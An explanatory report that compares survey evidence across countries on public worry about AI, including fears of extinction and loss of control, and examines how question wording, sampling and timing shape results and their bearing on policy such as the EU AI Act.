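# How countries differ in public attitudes to advanced AI risk, and whether the differences shaped policy

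## What is being compared, and which decisions might it explain?

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) differs between countries, and so does government policy. The European Union has a single law that covers AI across the economy, while the United States has no federal equivalent. Governments also disagree about whether anyone should slow the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One possible explanation is that governments adopt stricter rules where the public is more frightened of AI and lighter rules where it is more hopeful. Testing this requires a measure of opinion that is comparable across countries and a record of who made each decision and when. Even a perfect match between opinion and policy would not show that opinion shaped policy, because governments can also influence public opinion.

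Public attitudes to AI are hard to measure. In September 2026, two large surveys, each covering 37 countries, came out five days apart. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, reported that people were pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and inequality (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The polling company Gallup reported that optimism outweighed concern (Diego-Rosell 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Both findings can be right, because the two organisations asked different people different questions, and "concern about AI" covers several attitudes that need not go together.

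### Four attitudes

Most surveys measure general worry about AI's place in daily life, at work and in society. The Pew survey in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) asked more narrowly how worried people were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) counted people as worried if they chose "very" or "somewhat". That gave an average of about 60%, against a median of 34% "more concerned than excited" in the Pew survey. Much of the gap could come from the answer options alone, because a person who is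 equally hopeful and worried falls in Pew's middle category but counts as worried in the ISSP.

Gallup had the same problem when it tested its questions. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, in which interviewers asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Many participants would not choose, and one in India answered 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup replaced the question with a separate yes-or-no item for each feeling, so a respondent can now report being both happy and worried. Gallup's percentage for worry is therefore not directly comparable to Pew's percentage for concern.

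Fear of advanced AI risk is fear of harm from very capable systems, above all loss of human control, catastrophic misuse and human extinction. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. Few survey questions are so direct. General questions capture some of this fear but don't separate it from other worries. In Gallup's trial interviews, one South African said of AI that "This thing is gonna kill us", because it knows people's weaknesses. On the final questionnaire, someone with that fear and someone anxious about a call-centre job would both answer "yes" to feeling worried.

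Press accounts of polls often group the risks of advanced AI with other AI risks. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, on a poll by the research firm Public First, lists loss of human control alongside job losses and misuse by bad actors. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, but the figure doesn't show which risks they have in mind.

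Trust in regulators is a judgement about institutions, and it can vary while worry about AI stays the same. Pew asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer from "a lot" to "no trust at all", or say they were "not sure". In 2025, 49% of Australians and 47% of Greeks were mainly concerned about AI, but 65% of Australians trusted their own country to regulate it, compared with 22% of Greeks.

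Support for restricting AI is the attitude closest to policy, and it is also where question wording matters most. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for one. This is an elite cue, a signal from leaders, experts or the media that can change public opinion, and some of the support may be a response to it. Support for one restriction is also weak evidence of support for another, because a pause is a temporary stop, a slowdown is a deliberate reduction in pace, and a ban has no end date. People can also back a pause because they worry about jobs or dislike technology companies, without fearing extinction.

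### The surveys

Most of the cross-country evidence comes from five survey series. The Ipsos AI Monitor interviewed 23,532 adults in spring 2026. Pew's Global Attitudes Survey reached 28,333 adults outside the United States in 2025, with separate American samples. Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, has added AI questions to its World Poll. *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI* (Gil, 2026) reports that the results for 37 countries published in September 2026 are a first instalment. The ISSP dataset covers about 42,000 adults, and the European Commission's Eurobarometer includes roughly 1,000 interviews in most member states.

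| Series | Countries | Interview method | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 32 in 2026 | Online | Yearly |
| Pew Global Attitudes | 25 in 2025, 37 in 2026 | Telephone, face to face or online, depending on the country | Yearly; the concern-or-excitement question reached 25 countries in 2025 |
| Gallup World Poll | More than 140 planned, 37 published by September 2026 | Telephone or face to face | Yearly; this set of AI questions is new in 2026 |
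| ISSP, Digital Societies module | 29 | Varies by country | A different topic each year; first module on digital life |
| Eurobarometer | 27 EU members | Mainly face to face | Several rounds a year, with AI an occasional topic |

Different survey dates within a series can complicate comparisons as much as different methods. National teams collected the ISSP data between late 2022 and early 2026, a period that begins around the release of ChatGPT and ends after hundreds of millions of people were using AI daily. Differences between countries in that data may therefore partly reflect when each country was surveyed.

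### Who answers an online survey

An online panel is a list of people who have agreed to take surveys, usually for small rewards. Joining requires an internet connection, the ability to read the questionnaire and some spare time. Nearly everyone in Sweden qualifies, but in India or Indonesia the people who qualify are more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole.

Ipsos's Indian report, Ipsos (2026), is based on 1,000 online interviews with people in "NCCS A", the top tier of a market-research scheme that ranks Indian households by the main earner's schooling and the durable goods the household owns. Ipsos describes the results as the views of a higher socio-economic class, with a "more urban centric view".

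Pew interviewed people in their homes in Indonesia and India in 2025 and found that about 43% of Indonesians and 35% of Indians had heard nothing at all about AI. Another 19% of Indians gave no answer. An online panel will contain very few such people, which probably makes these countries look keener on AI than they are. Poushter and colleagues found that less educated people were generally more concerned about AI and that people who are online almost constantly were more often excited.

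Pollsters usually try to correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it, which means counting some respondents more heavily until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. This works only if respondents resemble the people of the same age and sex who are missing from the sample. Suppose that 40% of a country is online, and that 60% of those people are hopeful about AI, compared with 30% of everyone else. The true national figure is 42%. However carefully the pollster balances it by age, an online panel would still give a figure near 60%, because it includes no offline people to count more heavily.

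Telephone surveys can reach people who are not online, but they still leave out people without phones. The United Nations Development Programme surveyed 1,030 people each in India and Indonesia by telephone, according to its *2025 AI Survey Methodology*. Pew's American respondents mostly answer online, but people who never go online can also take part, because Pew recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses and interviews some respondents by telephone.

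These limits also apply to figures presented as "global". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium, puts the worldwide share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products at 59%, but that figure comes from the Ipsos surveys and so covers only people who answer online questionnaires. The same caution applies to the report's placing of South-East Asia among the most optimistic regions.

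### Margins of error and medians

Even a perfectly drawn sample will usually differ from the true figure. For a percentage near 50, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents the margin is 3.1 points, meaning that about 95 samples out of 100 would give a result within 3.1 points of the true figure.

Comparing two countries involves two such errors, which combine to √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points. So if 52% of one public and 48% of another are worried, with 1,000 respondents each, chance alone could explain the difference. The margin is the same for one country surveyed in two different years. In Pew's 2025 results, Poland (37% mainly concerned), France (35%), the Netherlands (34%) and Hungary (33%) are too close to rank reliably, but the 14-point difference between Greece and Hungary is far too large to be due to chance.

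Real margins of error are usually wider than the formula gives. Pew's March 2025 American sample had 3,605 people, for which the formula gives 1.6 points, but Pew states 1.9 because weighting reduces precision. The Ipsos total averages about 735 people per country, so some national samples must be well below 1,000. With 500 respondents per country, the margin is 4.4 points for one country and 6.2 for the difference between two. The formula also assumes random selection, which volunteer panels lack, and doesn't account for question wording, translation or groups missing from the sample.

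Pollsters often summarize results from many countries with a cross-country median, the middle value when the national percentages are ranked. The median gives Sweden and India equal weight, and it depends on which countries are included. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists all 25 countries from 2025 and adds 12 places: Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. None of the additions is in Europe or North America, where much of the strongest worry about AI is found.

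Changing which countries are included can shift a median substantially. In 2025, the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 34% across 25 countries. Adding 12 countries with shares below 29% would lower the median to 29%, and adding 12 with shares above 39% would raise it to 39%, even if nobody in the original 25 changed their mind. A trend is therefore reliable only when it is measured across countries that appear in both years. Pew medians and Ipsos averages also cover different sets of countries, in addition to any other differences between them.

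### The decisions

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states. It sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. Most other uses carry few or no obligations. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. Their developers must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test for "systemic risks", reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this last group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

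The Act addresses advanced AI risk mainly in this chapter, whose preamble mentions loss of control and help with biological or chemical weapons. The rest of the Act covers the kinds of problems people have in mind when they worry about AI in general. A public that worried about automated hiring but not about extinction could still get most of what it wanted from the law.

Three institutions make an EU law of this kind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a text. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, each take a position on it. Negotiators from all three then agree on a common text in closed talks called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. National opinion can therefore influence the law mainly through members of the Parliament and governments in the Council.

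A law like the AI Act needs a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) that together hold at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against. States with more than 35% of the population can block a law, but only if there are at least four of them, so Germany, France and Italy cannot do it alone even though they have about 47% of the EU's people. Any thirteen governments can block a law, whatever the size of their countries. A position that is popular in one country, even the largest, therefore changes the law only if other governments share it or decide to accommodate it.

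The international AI summits are meetings of governments, companies and researchers, held so far at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). They produce declarations and voluntary pledges without legal force, and each government decides whether to sign.

The third set of decisions concerns slowing frontier development. Governments took this up in 2026, and by September of that year executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, had called for it. Timing limits which surveys can help explain each decision. Negotiators settled the AI Act's main terms in December 2023, more than a year before Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI, and Gallup's new questions date from 2026. The useful evidence for the Act is therefore what Ipsos, the Eurobarometer and national pollsters had found by December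 2023. The 2026 surveys can bear directly only on the later decisions.

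## Which countries worry most about AI?

Americans ranked at or near the top in every large international survey that measured worry about AI in 2026. The order below them depends on who ran the survey and how they asked. Canadians, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders usually rank high, and Indians usually rank low. People in some other countries, including Brazil and South Korea, can move from one end of the list to the other when the question changes.

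### The 2026 results

Pew's survey has the largest sample of those with full results. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. Across those countries, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a median of 41% felt both equally.

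The 2025 medians were 34% and 42%. The two rounds cover different countries, but concern probably rose in many of the original 25. Most of the places Pew added are middle-income, and a chapter title in its 2026 report describes concern as "especially widespread in high-income countries". Adding them should have lowered the median, but it rose three points. Lippert also reports growing concern in some places.

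The newest American figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 50% a year earlier, but a two-point difference between samples of this size could be due to chance.

In the 2025 round, Poushter and colleagues found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI. Only Italy matched the American figure, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, where the figure probably partly reflects the many people who had never heard of AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that the largest group in 15 of the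 25 countries was equally concerned and excited, and that mainly excited people were not the largest group in any country.

Ipsos asks about products and services that use AI. It asks whether they make people excited and, separately, whether they make people nervous, so one person can agree with both statements. Half of respondents across the 32 countries were nervous and almost as many were excited. In many cases these were the same people, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). The regional averages that Ipsos gives are far apart on excitement:

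| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

The two Asia-Pacific figures add up to 116%, so on average at least 16% of people there were both excited and nervous. People in Asia-Pacific were about as nervous as Europeans, so the two regions differ almost entirely in excitement, which Ipsos's online panels probably exaggerate in countries such as India and Indonesia. Britain looks more like North America than like the rest of Europe, with 62% nervous and 29% excited in Ipsos's *The British reserve*.

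Gallup's results are more positive. In 34 of its 37 countries, more adults reported positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Among people who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries thought it would improve their daily lives, and majorities in 18 thought it would be good for their country.

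Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta rank near the top for worry. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because many people in these rich countries use AI every day. Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results for Germany or France, so the label is based on only some Western countries.

Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse, and GZERO Media (2026) published the results in June. The balance of answers was most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany. It was most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Just over a third of all respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Many described scenarios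 in which AI takes control.

*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) summarises a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven countries of continental Europe. Half of Americans said that AI's effects on society were already negative, as did 46% of Britons and 35% of continental Europeans.

The table sets eight countries side by side. The British figure under Pew is the midpoint between women (47%) and men (32%).

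| Country | Pew 2025: more concerned than excited | Public First 2026: will AI make society better or worse? | Mandate 2026: AI's effects on society so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | Most negative, with Canada | 50% negative |
| Britain | About 40% | Fourth most negative | 46% negative |
| France | 35% | Third most negative | 44% neutral or don't know |
| Germany | Between 19% and 47% | Fifth most negative | 41% neutral or don't know |
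| Italy | 50% | Not included | 45% neutral or don't know |
| Poland | 37% | Among the middle six | 43% neutral or don't know |
| Japan | Between 19% and 47% | Among the middle six | Not included |
| India | 19% | Third most positive | Not included |

### Why Pew and Gallup reached opposite headlines

Pew's pessimistic headline of 17 September 2026 and Gallup's positive one five days later clash partly because Pew's was about jobs and Gallup's was about feelings. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot and also think it will put colleagues out of work. In Australia, South Korea and the United States, roughly seven in ten adults or more expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades. The American figure was 71%, the third highest of the 37 countries according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The expectation was more common in high-income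 countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026).

But Pew also asked about feelings and also got a negative balance. Concern exceeded excitement in every country in its 2025 survey except Israel and South Korea, according to the Economics Observatory, a British economics website. Canada, Britain and the Netherlands therefore had a negative balance in Pew's survey. All three had a positive balance in Gallup's, even though they ranked near the top for worry. Differences in which countries were surveyed cannot explain opposite results in the same countries, and one year is a short time for so many people to change their minds.

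The answer formats matter more. Pew makes people weigh their two feelings against each other, while Gallup's separate yes-or-no items record whether a feeling is present but not whether it is the stronger one. The same person can therefore look quite different in the two surveys:

| Respondent | Pew | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Worried, with no positive feelings | More concerned than excited | Yes to worried, no to happy |
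| Mostly worried, a little happy | More concerned than excited | Yes to both |
| Worried and happy in equal measure | Equally concerned and excited | Yes to both |
| Mostly happy, a little worried | More excited than concerned | Yes to both |
| Has never heard of AI | Gets the question, may not answer | Does not get the question |

The 41% or so who feel both equally would not by themselves produce the reversal. If 35 of 100 people are mainly concerned, 45 feel both equally and 20 are mainly excited, concern leads by 35 to 20 in Pew's format. If the same people answered Gallup's questions, with the 45 saying yes to both feelings and everyone else reporting only their main one, the negative side would lead by 80 to 65. The gap is 15 points in both cases because each ambivalent person adds one to each side.

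The positive side takes the lead only if many of the mainly concerned people also feel something pleasant and few of the mainly excited people also feel worried. Suppose 25 of the 35 concerned people also say AI makes them happy, and 5 of the 20 excited people also say it worries them. The positive side then leads by 90 to 85, though nobody's opinion has changed. This is plausible, since people can worry about AI in general and still like the AI tool on their phone. Testing it would require asking the same people both sets of questions.

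Gallup's choice of emotions may also affect its scores. Its list includes sadness as well as worry, according to Lau and Nugroho, and many people who worry about AI would not say it makes them sad. If Gallup averages its negative items, a rarely chosen one would lower the negative score even where worry is common. That would fit the Netherlands, which is among the most worried countries in Gallup's data but scores positive overall.

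Gallup asks its attitude questions only of people who have heard of AI, while Pew asks everyone. The median share who had heard of AI was 81%, so Gallup's results exclude about a fifth of adults in a typical country. Leaving out the least aware should make a public look keener on AI, because in many countries people who had heard a lot about it were more often mainly excited. In South Korea in 2025, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

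Excluding people who have never heard of AI would probably have a modest effect. If concern led excitement by 15 points in a whole country and by 40 points among the fifth who had never heard of AI, it would still lead by about 9 points among everyone else. The effect would often be smaller, because people who know little about AI are more likely to give Pew no answer.

Most of the contradiction arises because Pew asks people to weigh their feelings about AI, while Gallup asks them to list them. Pew's format is probably more useful for political purposes, because a voter deciding whether to support a restriction must weigh hopes against fears. Gallup's format shows how many worried people also like something about AI and might resent losing it, which Pew's does not. The two organisations agree on geography. Pew found concern most widespread in high-income countries, and Diego-Rosell reports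 high levels of worry in Western ones.

### Europe is not one bloc

European countries differ a good deal in how much they worry about AI, although regional averages make Europe look similar to North America but less worried. In Pew's 2025 data, concern was far more common in Italy and Greece than in the Netherlands, France or Hungary. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35, a larger gap than between any two countries in the survey.

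Mandate's results show a different division, between people who have made up their minds about AI and those who have not. In Hungary and Italy, 45% of people gave a neutral answer or said they did not know what to think of AI's merits, compared with 44% in France, 43% in Poland and 41% in Germany. Dessewffy interprets this as a sign that continental publics are still forming a view, whereas the British and American publics already have one.

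The reading is fair, but it weakens the claim that continental Europeans are less hostile. If Italy matched the continental average, 35% of Italians would call AI's effects negative, 20% would call them positive, and 45% would be undecided. Nearly two-thirds of the Italians with an opinion would then have a negative one. Part of the gap between 35% and the American 50% is indecision, and undecided people can move either way.

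The link between party politics and attitudes to AI also differs between countries. As many as 57% of progressive voters in Britain and the United States see AI as harmful, while most comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain give positive or neutral answers. Weekly chatbot use is 65% in Spain, 47% in the United States and 37% in Britain. When Mandate asked about a data centre next door, 63% of Americans called it bad news, and the European figures were between a third and a half of that. Dessewffy uses these numbers to urge European progressives not to copy Anglo-American hostility to AI, and the essay stresses the contrast more than the variation within continental Europe.

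The contrast is uncertain in France's case because surveys disagree. Pew found the French 15 points less concerned than Americans, but Public First found France the most negative country outside North America, ahead of Britain. YouGov asked people in 17 markets how they feel about AI's growing role in everyday life over the next decade. France had the largest share who chose "concerned", at 27%, compared with 26% in the United States and 25% in Britain. These figures are too close to rank, but they put the French alongside the British and Americans, whereas Mandate's continental average would not.

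Italy tied with the United States as the most worried country in Pew's 2025 survey, yet it had one of the largest undecided groups in Mandate's survey a year later. The questions may explain this. Pew asked how AI's growing presence in daily life makes people feel, while Mandate asked them to judge what AI has done to society. Someone can be uneasy about where a technology is going without having a settled view on its effects so far.

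### What changes with the wording

In the same YouGov survey, how worried a country appears can depend on whether "cautious" counts as worried. Across all markets, 22% of people described themselves as cautious, 17% as concerned, 16% as optimistic and 7% as excited. Indonesians (34%) and Poles (33%) were the most likely to choose "cautious". Counting caution as worry would put Indonesia near the top of the list, though cautious people may simply intend to be careful. Stanford HAI, by contrast, working from Ipsos's data, places South-East Asia among the most optimistic regions.

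Brazil is the most striking example of how a country's ranking can depend on the question asked. About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 interviews, level with Australia and Greece, but Brazil had the fourth most positive balance of the 15 countries in Public First's poll. Pew asked about feelings and Public First asked for a forecast, so Brazilians may well be uneasy about AI in their own lives while expecting the country to gain from it. South Korea had the smallest share of mainly concerned people in 2025, but in 2026 it was one of the three countries where expectations of job losses were highest.

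Which age group worries more also depends on the question. In 18 of the 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, older people were more likely than younger people to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life. But in Pew's 2026 survey, people aged 18 to 34 were more fearful than older people about AI's effect on jobs in several countries, including Canada, France, Sweden, India and Indonesia. Country rankings on general worry and on job fears can therefore reflect the views of different age groups.

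Estimates of how many people are enthusiastic about AI are the least dependable of all. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 21 countries for Google and released the results in January. According to Google's summary, 33% of Americans were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks, compared with 69% of people in both India and Mexico. Pew found only 9% of Americans mainly excited, and in 2025 no more than three in ten in any country. Pew offered a middle option, which 37% of Americans chose, and this probably accounts for much of the American gap. In India the sample also matters, because Pew interviewed people face to face.

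Even so, Americans were far less excited than Indians in both surveys, despite the different wording. Rich English-speaking publics are more negative than average on nearly every measure. This is most consistent in the United States and Canada, but it also holds for Britain on most questions and for Australia and New Zealand in the surveys that report them separately. Language alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Nigeria, where English is the official language, was the most positive country in Public First's poll. India is reliably near the positive end, and much of Asia is more excited than Europe or North America, though not clearly less nervous. Japan falls between the extremes in the surveys that rank it.

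Evidence of change over time is weaker than evidence of differences between countries. In 17 of the 28 countries Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to think that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks. If each country were equally likely to move up or down by chance, 17 or more would move down about one time in six. Ipsos itself says attitudes have hardly shifted since they jumped between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT's release. Pew, Ipsos and Public First had all finished interviewing by the end of June 2026, so their figures do not reflect any reaction to European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen speaking in favour of slowing AI development that September.

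## Which publics fear that AI could escape human control or end humanity?

In September 2026 Public First, polling for the news organisation Politico, asked people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In every country more than half of respondents called the risk at least moderate. Most other polls on extinction cover a single country and use their own wording, so this one is the best basis for comparing countries.

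### One question in six countries

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the American interviews took place online between 13 and 15 September with 2,064 adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Of these adults, 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% "moderate". These add up to the 63% reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Other outlets wrote "about two-thirds", although 63% is closer to three-fifths.

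Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The remaining 15% or so were presumably unsure. The article's title goes further than the poll, because someone can consider a risk moderate without being terrified of it.

In France, 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk. Loupia (2026) writes in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to share that view. The national totals ran from 55% to 65%, according to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, an Azerbaijani report on Politico's findings. The American and French totals are both below 65%, so the highest total is Britain's or Canada's, unless Politico rounded the range.

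The differences among those four countries are too small to rank them, but the lower-scoring of Germany and Spain was about seven points behind France. That gap exceeds the margin of error for a difference between two countries, which would be 4.4 points even with only 1,000 respondents per country.

Americans stand out more for the strength of their answers than for the total. In the United States, 17% thought destruction almost certain. The average across the six countries was 12%, which implies an average of about 11% for the other five. Some 22% of Americans saw little or no risk, the lowest share among the six countries, where the highest was 33%. The share choosing "moderate" was nearly the same in the United States (26%) as across the six countries (25.8%).

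Among Americans who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. That ten-point gap is as wide as the one between the highest and lowest of the six countries. Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, so most of his voters disagree with him on this point. The two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain".

### Does fear of extinction follow general worry?

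The table compares the extinction answers with two measures of general worry about AI in the United States, France, Britain, Germany and Italy.

| Country | Public First, September 2026: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Public First, June 2026: will AI make society better or worse? | Pew 2025: more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | Most negative, with Canada | 50% |
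| France | 62% | Third most negative | 35% |
| Britain | Not clearly below France, at most 65% | Fourth most negative | About 40% |
| Germany | Clearly below France, at least 55% | Fifth most negative | Between 19% and 47% |
| Italy | Not included | Not included | 50% |

Only four countries can be compared, because Italy has no extinction figure. Germany comes last in both Public First polls, and the other three are too close on extinction to show whether their order differs from June's. This is weak support for a link between the two attitudes, because Germany would have a one-in-four chance of coming last in September even if they were unrelated.

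Pew's figures on concern about AI in daily life match fears of destruction less well. Americans were 15 points more likely than the French to be mainly concerned, but less than one point more likely to see at least a moderate risk of destruction. A YouGov survey of nine Western countries similarly found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Fear of extinction is also lower in Germany and Spain than in the English-speaking countries, but in France it is similar to the English-speaking level.

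One likely reason is that Pew's question covers hopes for AI and the extinction question does not. Someone who expects a lot from AI in medicine may tell Pew that they are equally concerned and excited, and still tell Public First that AI could destroy humanity. If countries differ more in their hopes for AI than in their fears, as the Ipsos averages for Europe and Asia suggest, their answers should be closer together on a question that leaves hope out. In the Mandate survey that Dessewffy describes, 44% of the French were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. If the French samples in the two polls were alike, at least 6% of French adults must be undecided about AI's merits and also see a real chance that it destroys humanity. A person can hold both views, because they can be unsure whether a technology is good for society and still think it could go very badly wrong.

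In an older comparison, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, asked Americans and Dutch people to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, without mentioning AI. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, according to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The samples were small, so the four-point gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large American lead in worry that Pew found when it asked about AI in daily life.

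General worry about AI is therefore a poor measure of fear of extinction. France ranks well below the United States on Pew's question about general worry, but the two are level on fear of extinction.

### Asia

There is little comparable evidence from Asia. Public First's September poll included no Asian country. Its June survey, which GZERO Media reported, and Pew's 2025 survey covered several Asian countries, but their national comparisons are about general worry. Neither included China, so they cannot show whether people there fear extinction more or less than people in the West.

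Evidence from the West gives little reason to assume that publics excited about AI are not afraid of it. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and that people who never used the tools were less concerned. In Spain, 65% of people use chatbots every week, yet fear of extinction is among the two lowest of the six countries. Familiarity can therefore go with either more fear or less, so high use in India or Vietnam is very weak evidence of how people there would answer.

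### How large a risk do people have in mind?

The majorities in the September poll depend on counting people who called the risk "moderate". Without them, the American figure falls from 63% to 37%. No national total was above 65%, and an average of 25.8% chose "moderate", so the average share who chose "significant" or "almost certain" was at most about 39%.

It is also unclear what probability "moderate" stands for. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone who agreed could reasonably choose "moderate", because 10% is far from likely, or "significant", because the outcome would be so terrible. Rethink Priorities once asked Americans for a number. The most common answer was about a 1% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100,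 but the median was around 15%. If those respondents resembled the Americans in the September poll, "moderate" must begin below 15%, because 63% of people in the September poll chose it or something stronger, while only half of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave 15% or more.

The finding that 17% of Americans thought destruction almost certain needs similarly careful interpretation. Some may have meant only that it is almost certainly possible. Others may expect the world to end for many reasons, of which AI is only the latest. In 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov that the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, and 51% said the same of the next thousand years.

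Questions about concern are harder still to turn into probabilities. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who puts it at 30% but centuries away may not be concerned at all. The wording also sets a low bar, because "could potentially threaten" includes dangers that never materialise. Asking about concern and setting a low bar both help explain why Quinnipiac's figure is ten points higher than Public First's, though the two US polls were two weeks apart.

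In a YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. This is close to Quinnipiac's total, but fewer Britons were "very" concerned (29%, against 38% of Americans). The pollsters, dates and wordings all differ, so the nine-point gap is weak evidence that Americans are more worried, though it fits the stronger American answers in the six-country poll.

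On 10 September YouGov asked Britons a blunter question: whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life*, 2026). Neither option clearly fits people who see a small but serious risk, since someone who thinks there is a 2% chance could defend either answer. "Ending all human life" is also a stricter test than "destroy humanity", which some people will take to include the collapse of civilisation.

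For the same reason, the nearest American figure from 2023 is useful only as history. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that May found that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). Fear may have grown over the next three years of rapid progress in AI, even though 61% is close to 63%, because threatening civilisation is a milder outcome than destroying humanity.

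### Loss of control or misuse?

People can believe that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to escape human control. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. At least 40% of Americans were concerned about human survival but did not regard autonomous agents as the greater worry, even if everyone in the 33% was also concerned about survival. Many of them were probably thinking of a terrorist or a hostile government using AI.

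French answers are more evenly balanced between loss of control and misuse, perhaps because people did not have to choose one. In CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, 75% of French people feared losing control of some AI systems, and 78% worried that AI could help someone design chemical or biological weapons. CeSIA is a French organisation that works on AI safety, so it has an interest in the result. Losing control of "some" systems is much less severe than extinction, which may be why 75% is well above the 62% in the six-country poll.

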